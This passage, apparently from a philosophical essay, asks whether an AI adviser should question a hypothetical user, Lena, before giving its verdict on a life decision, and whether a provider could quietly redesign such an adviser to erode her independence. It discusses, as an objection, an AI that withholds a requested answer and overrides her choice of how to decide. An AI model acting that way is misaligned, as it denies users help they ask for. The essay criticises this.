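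Someone Lena is referred to can give her permission to act, which AI advice often lacks. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares an online community's replies to people seeking advice with replies by AI models. The community was readier to give permission for a concrete step, such as leaving a partner. The models affirmed general entitlements, such as deserving respect, about four times as often as they authorised action. A hesitant person may need permission, though the community sometimes treated facts as settled that the models rightly left open. Lena's sister knows more of those facts than strangers do, but she may also want Lena to move closer to her, and Lena should allow for that. A referral is useless or even harmful for someone like the pregnant woman whose family would condemn her for asking.

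Lena can have all four, but the order matters. If the AI starts with a few questions and then suggests that she talk to her sister, she will have a tentative answer before she hears its verdict and can ask about any difference between the two. If it starts with the verdict, she may spend the rest of the evening looking for reasons to agree with it.

### Is it paternalistic to withhold the answer?

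Suppose Lena is tired and doesn't want questions. She knows the AI has a view and asks for it. If the AI replies, "What feels right to you?", it treats her as a pupil when she hasn't asked to be taught. She can still spend the ten years as she likes, so this is milder than overriding her choice of life. But the AI overrides her choice about how to decide, and it does so for her own good.

This is a good objection to an adviser that refuses to answer, but not to one that first asks Lena whether she would like to think the question through. Manzini and colleagues want assistants to help users improve themselves if those users ask for it, and in the way they expect. They do not claim that everyone should use an assistant for this. Lena could agree in January that the AI will start with questions whenever a decision affects more than a year of her life, and that it will give its verdict as soon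 as she asks a second time. She would then have chosen the delay herself, as a crossword solver chooses not to look at the solutions.

*HumanAgencyBench* considered a test that supports this reply, in which models were asked to follow tedious but harmless instructions, such as making an edit, reversing it and making it again. Doing what a user asks can support her agency even if the AI cannot see the point, because she may not have time to explain.

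The AI should always give some answers immediately, such as a warning about the solvents in Lena's workshop. It also should not pretend to have no opinion in order to make her think. But if it knows no better than she does whether a life of boats is worth more than a life of music, it withholds nothing by saying so.

Someone still has to decide what the AI does for people who have never stated a preference, and many of them will keep whatever setting they are given. The least presumptuous default seems to be answering direct questions directly, but offering to think them through first when the stakes are high. People will get less practice this way than if the AI required them to answer questions first, but adults may reasonably choose to accept that drawback.

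### Is her independence still a gift?

The other objection is that Lena's AI encourages her to think for herself only because the provider built it that way, and the provider could make it issue orders next month. She would still be subject to the provider's power, just as the kindly master's slave would still be a slave if his master taught him to reason.

The reply depends on what the AI has given Lena. A teacher who taught her to read cannot take that ability back by changing his mind. If years of answering the AI's good questions have taught her to work out what she wants, she will keep that skill when the AI is gone, as long as she keeps using it. This is why Landes, Voinea and Uszkai ask what remains when a person no longer has her adviser.

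However, the provider can withdraw Lena's permission to decide. Design alone cannot prevent this, because whoever can design the AI can redesign it. Lena would still need enforceable law or a copy of the adviser that nobody else can alter.

Lena's skills would still make the provider's power less dangerous, since she could manage without the AI and would be quicker to question strange advice. But the provider could gradually weaken those skills by having the AI ask slightly fewer questions and give slightly more verdicts each month. Lena might welcome the convenience. Her sister, who used to hear her reasons for each big decision, might be the first to notice that Lena had stopped giving them.
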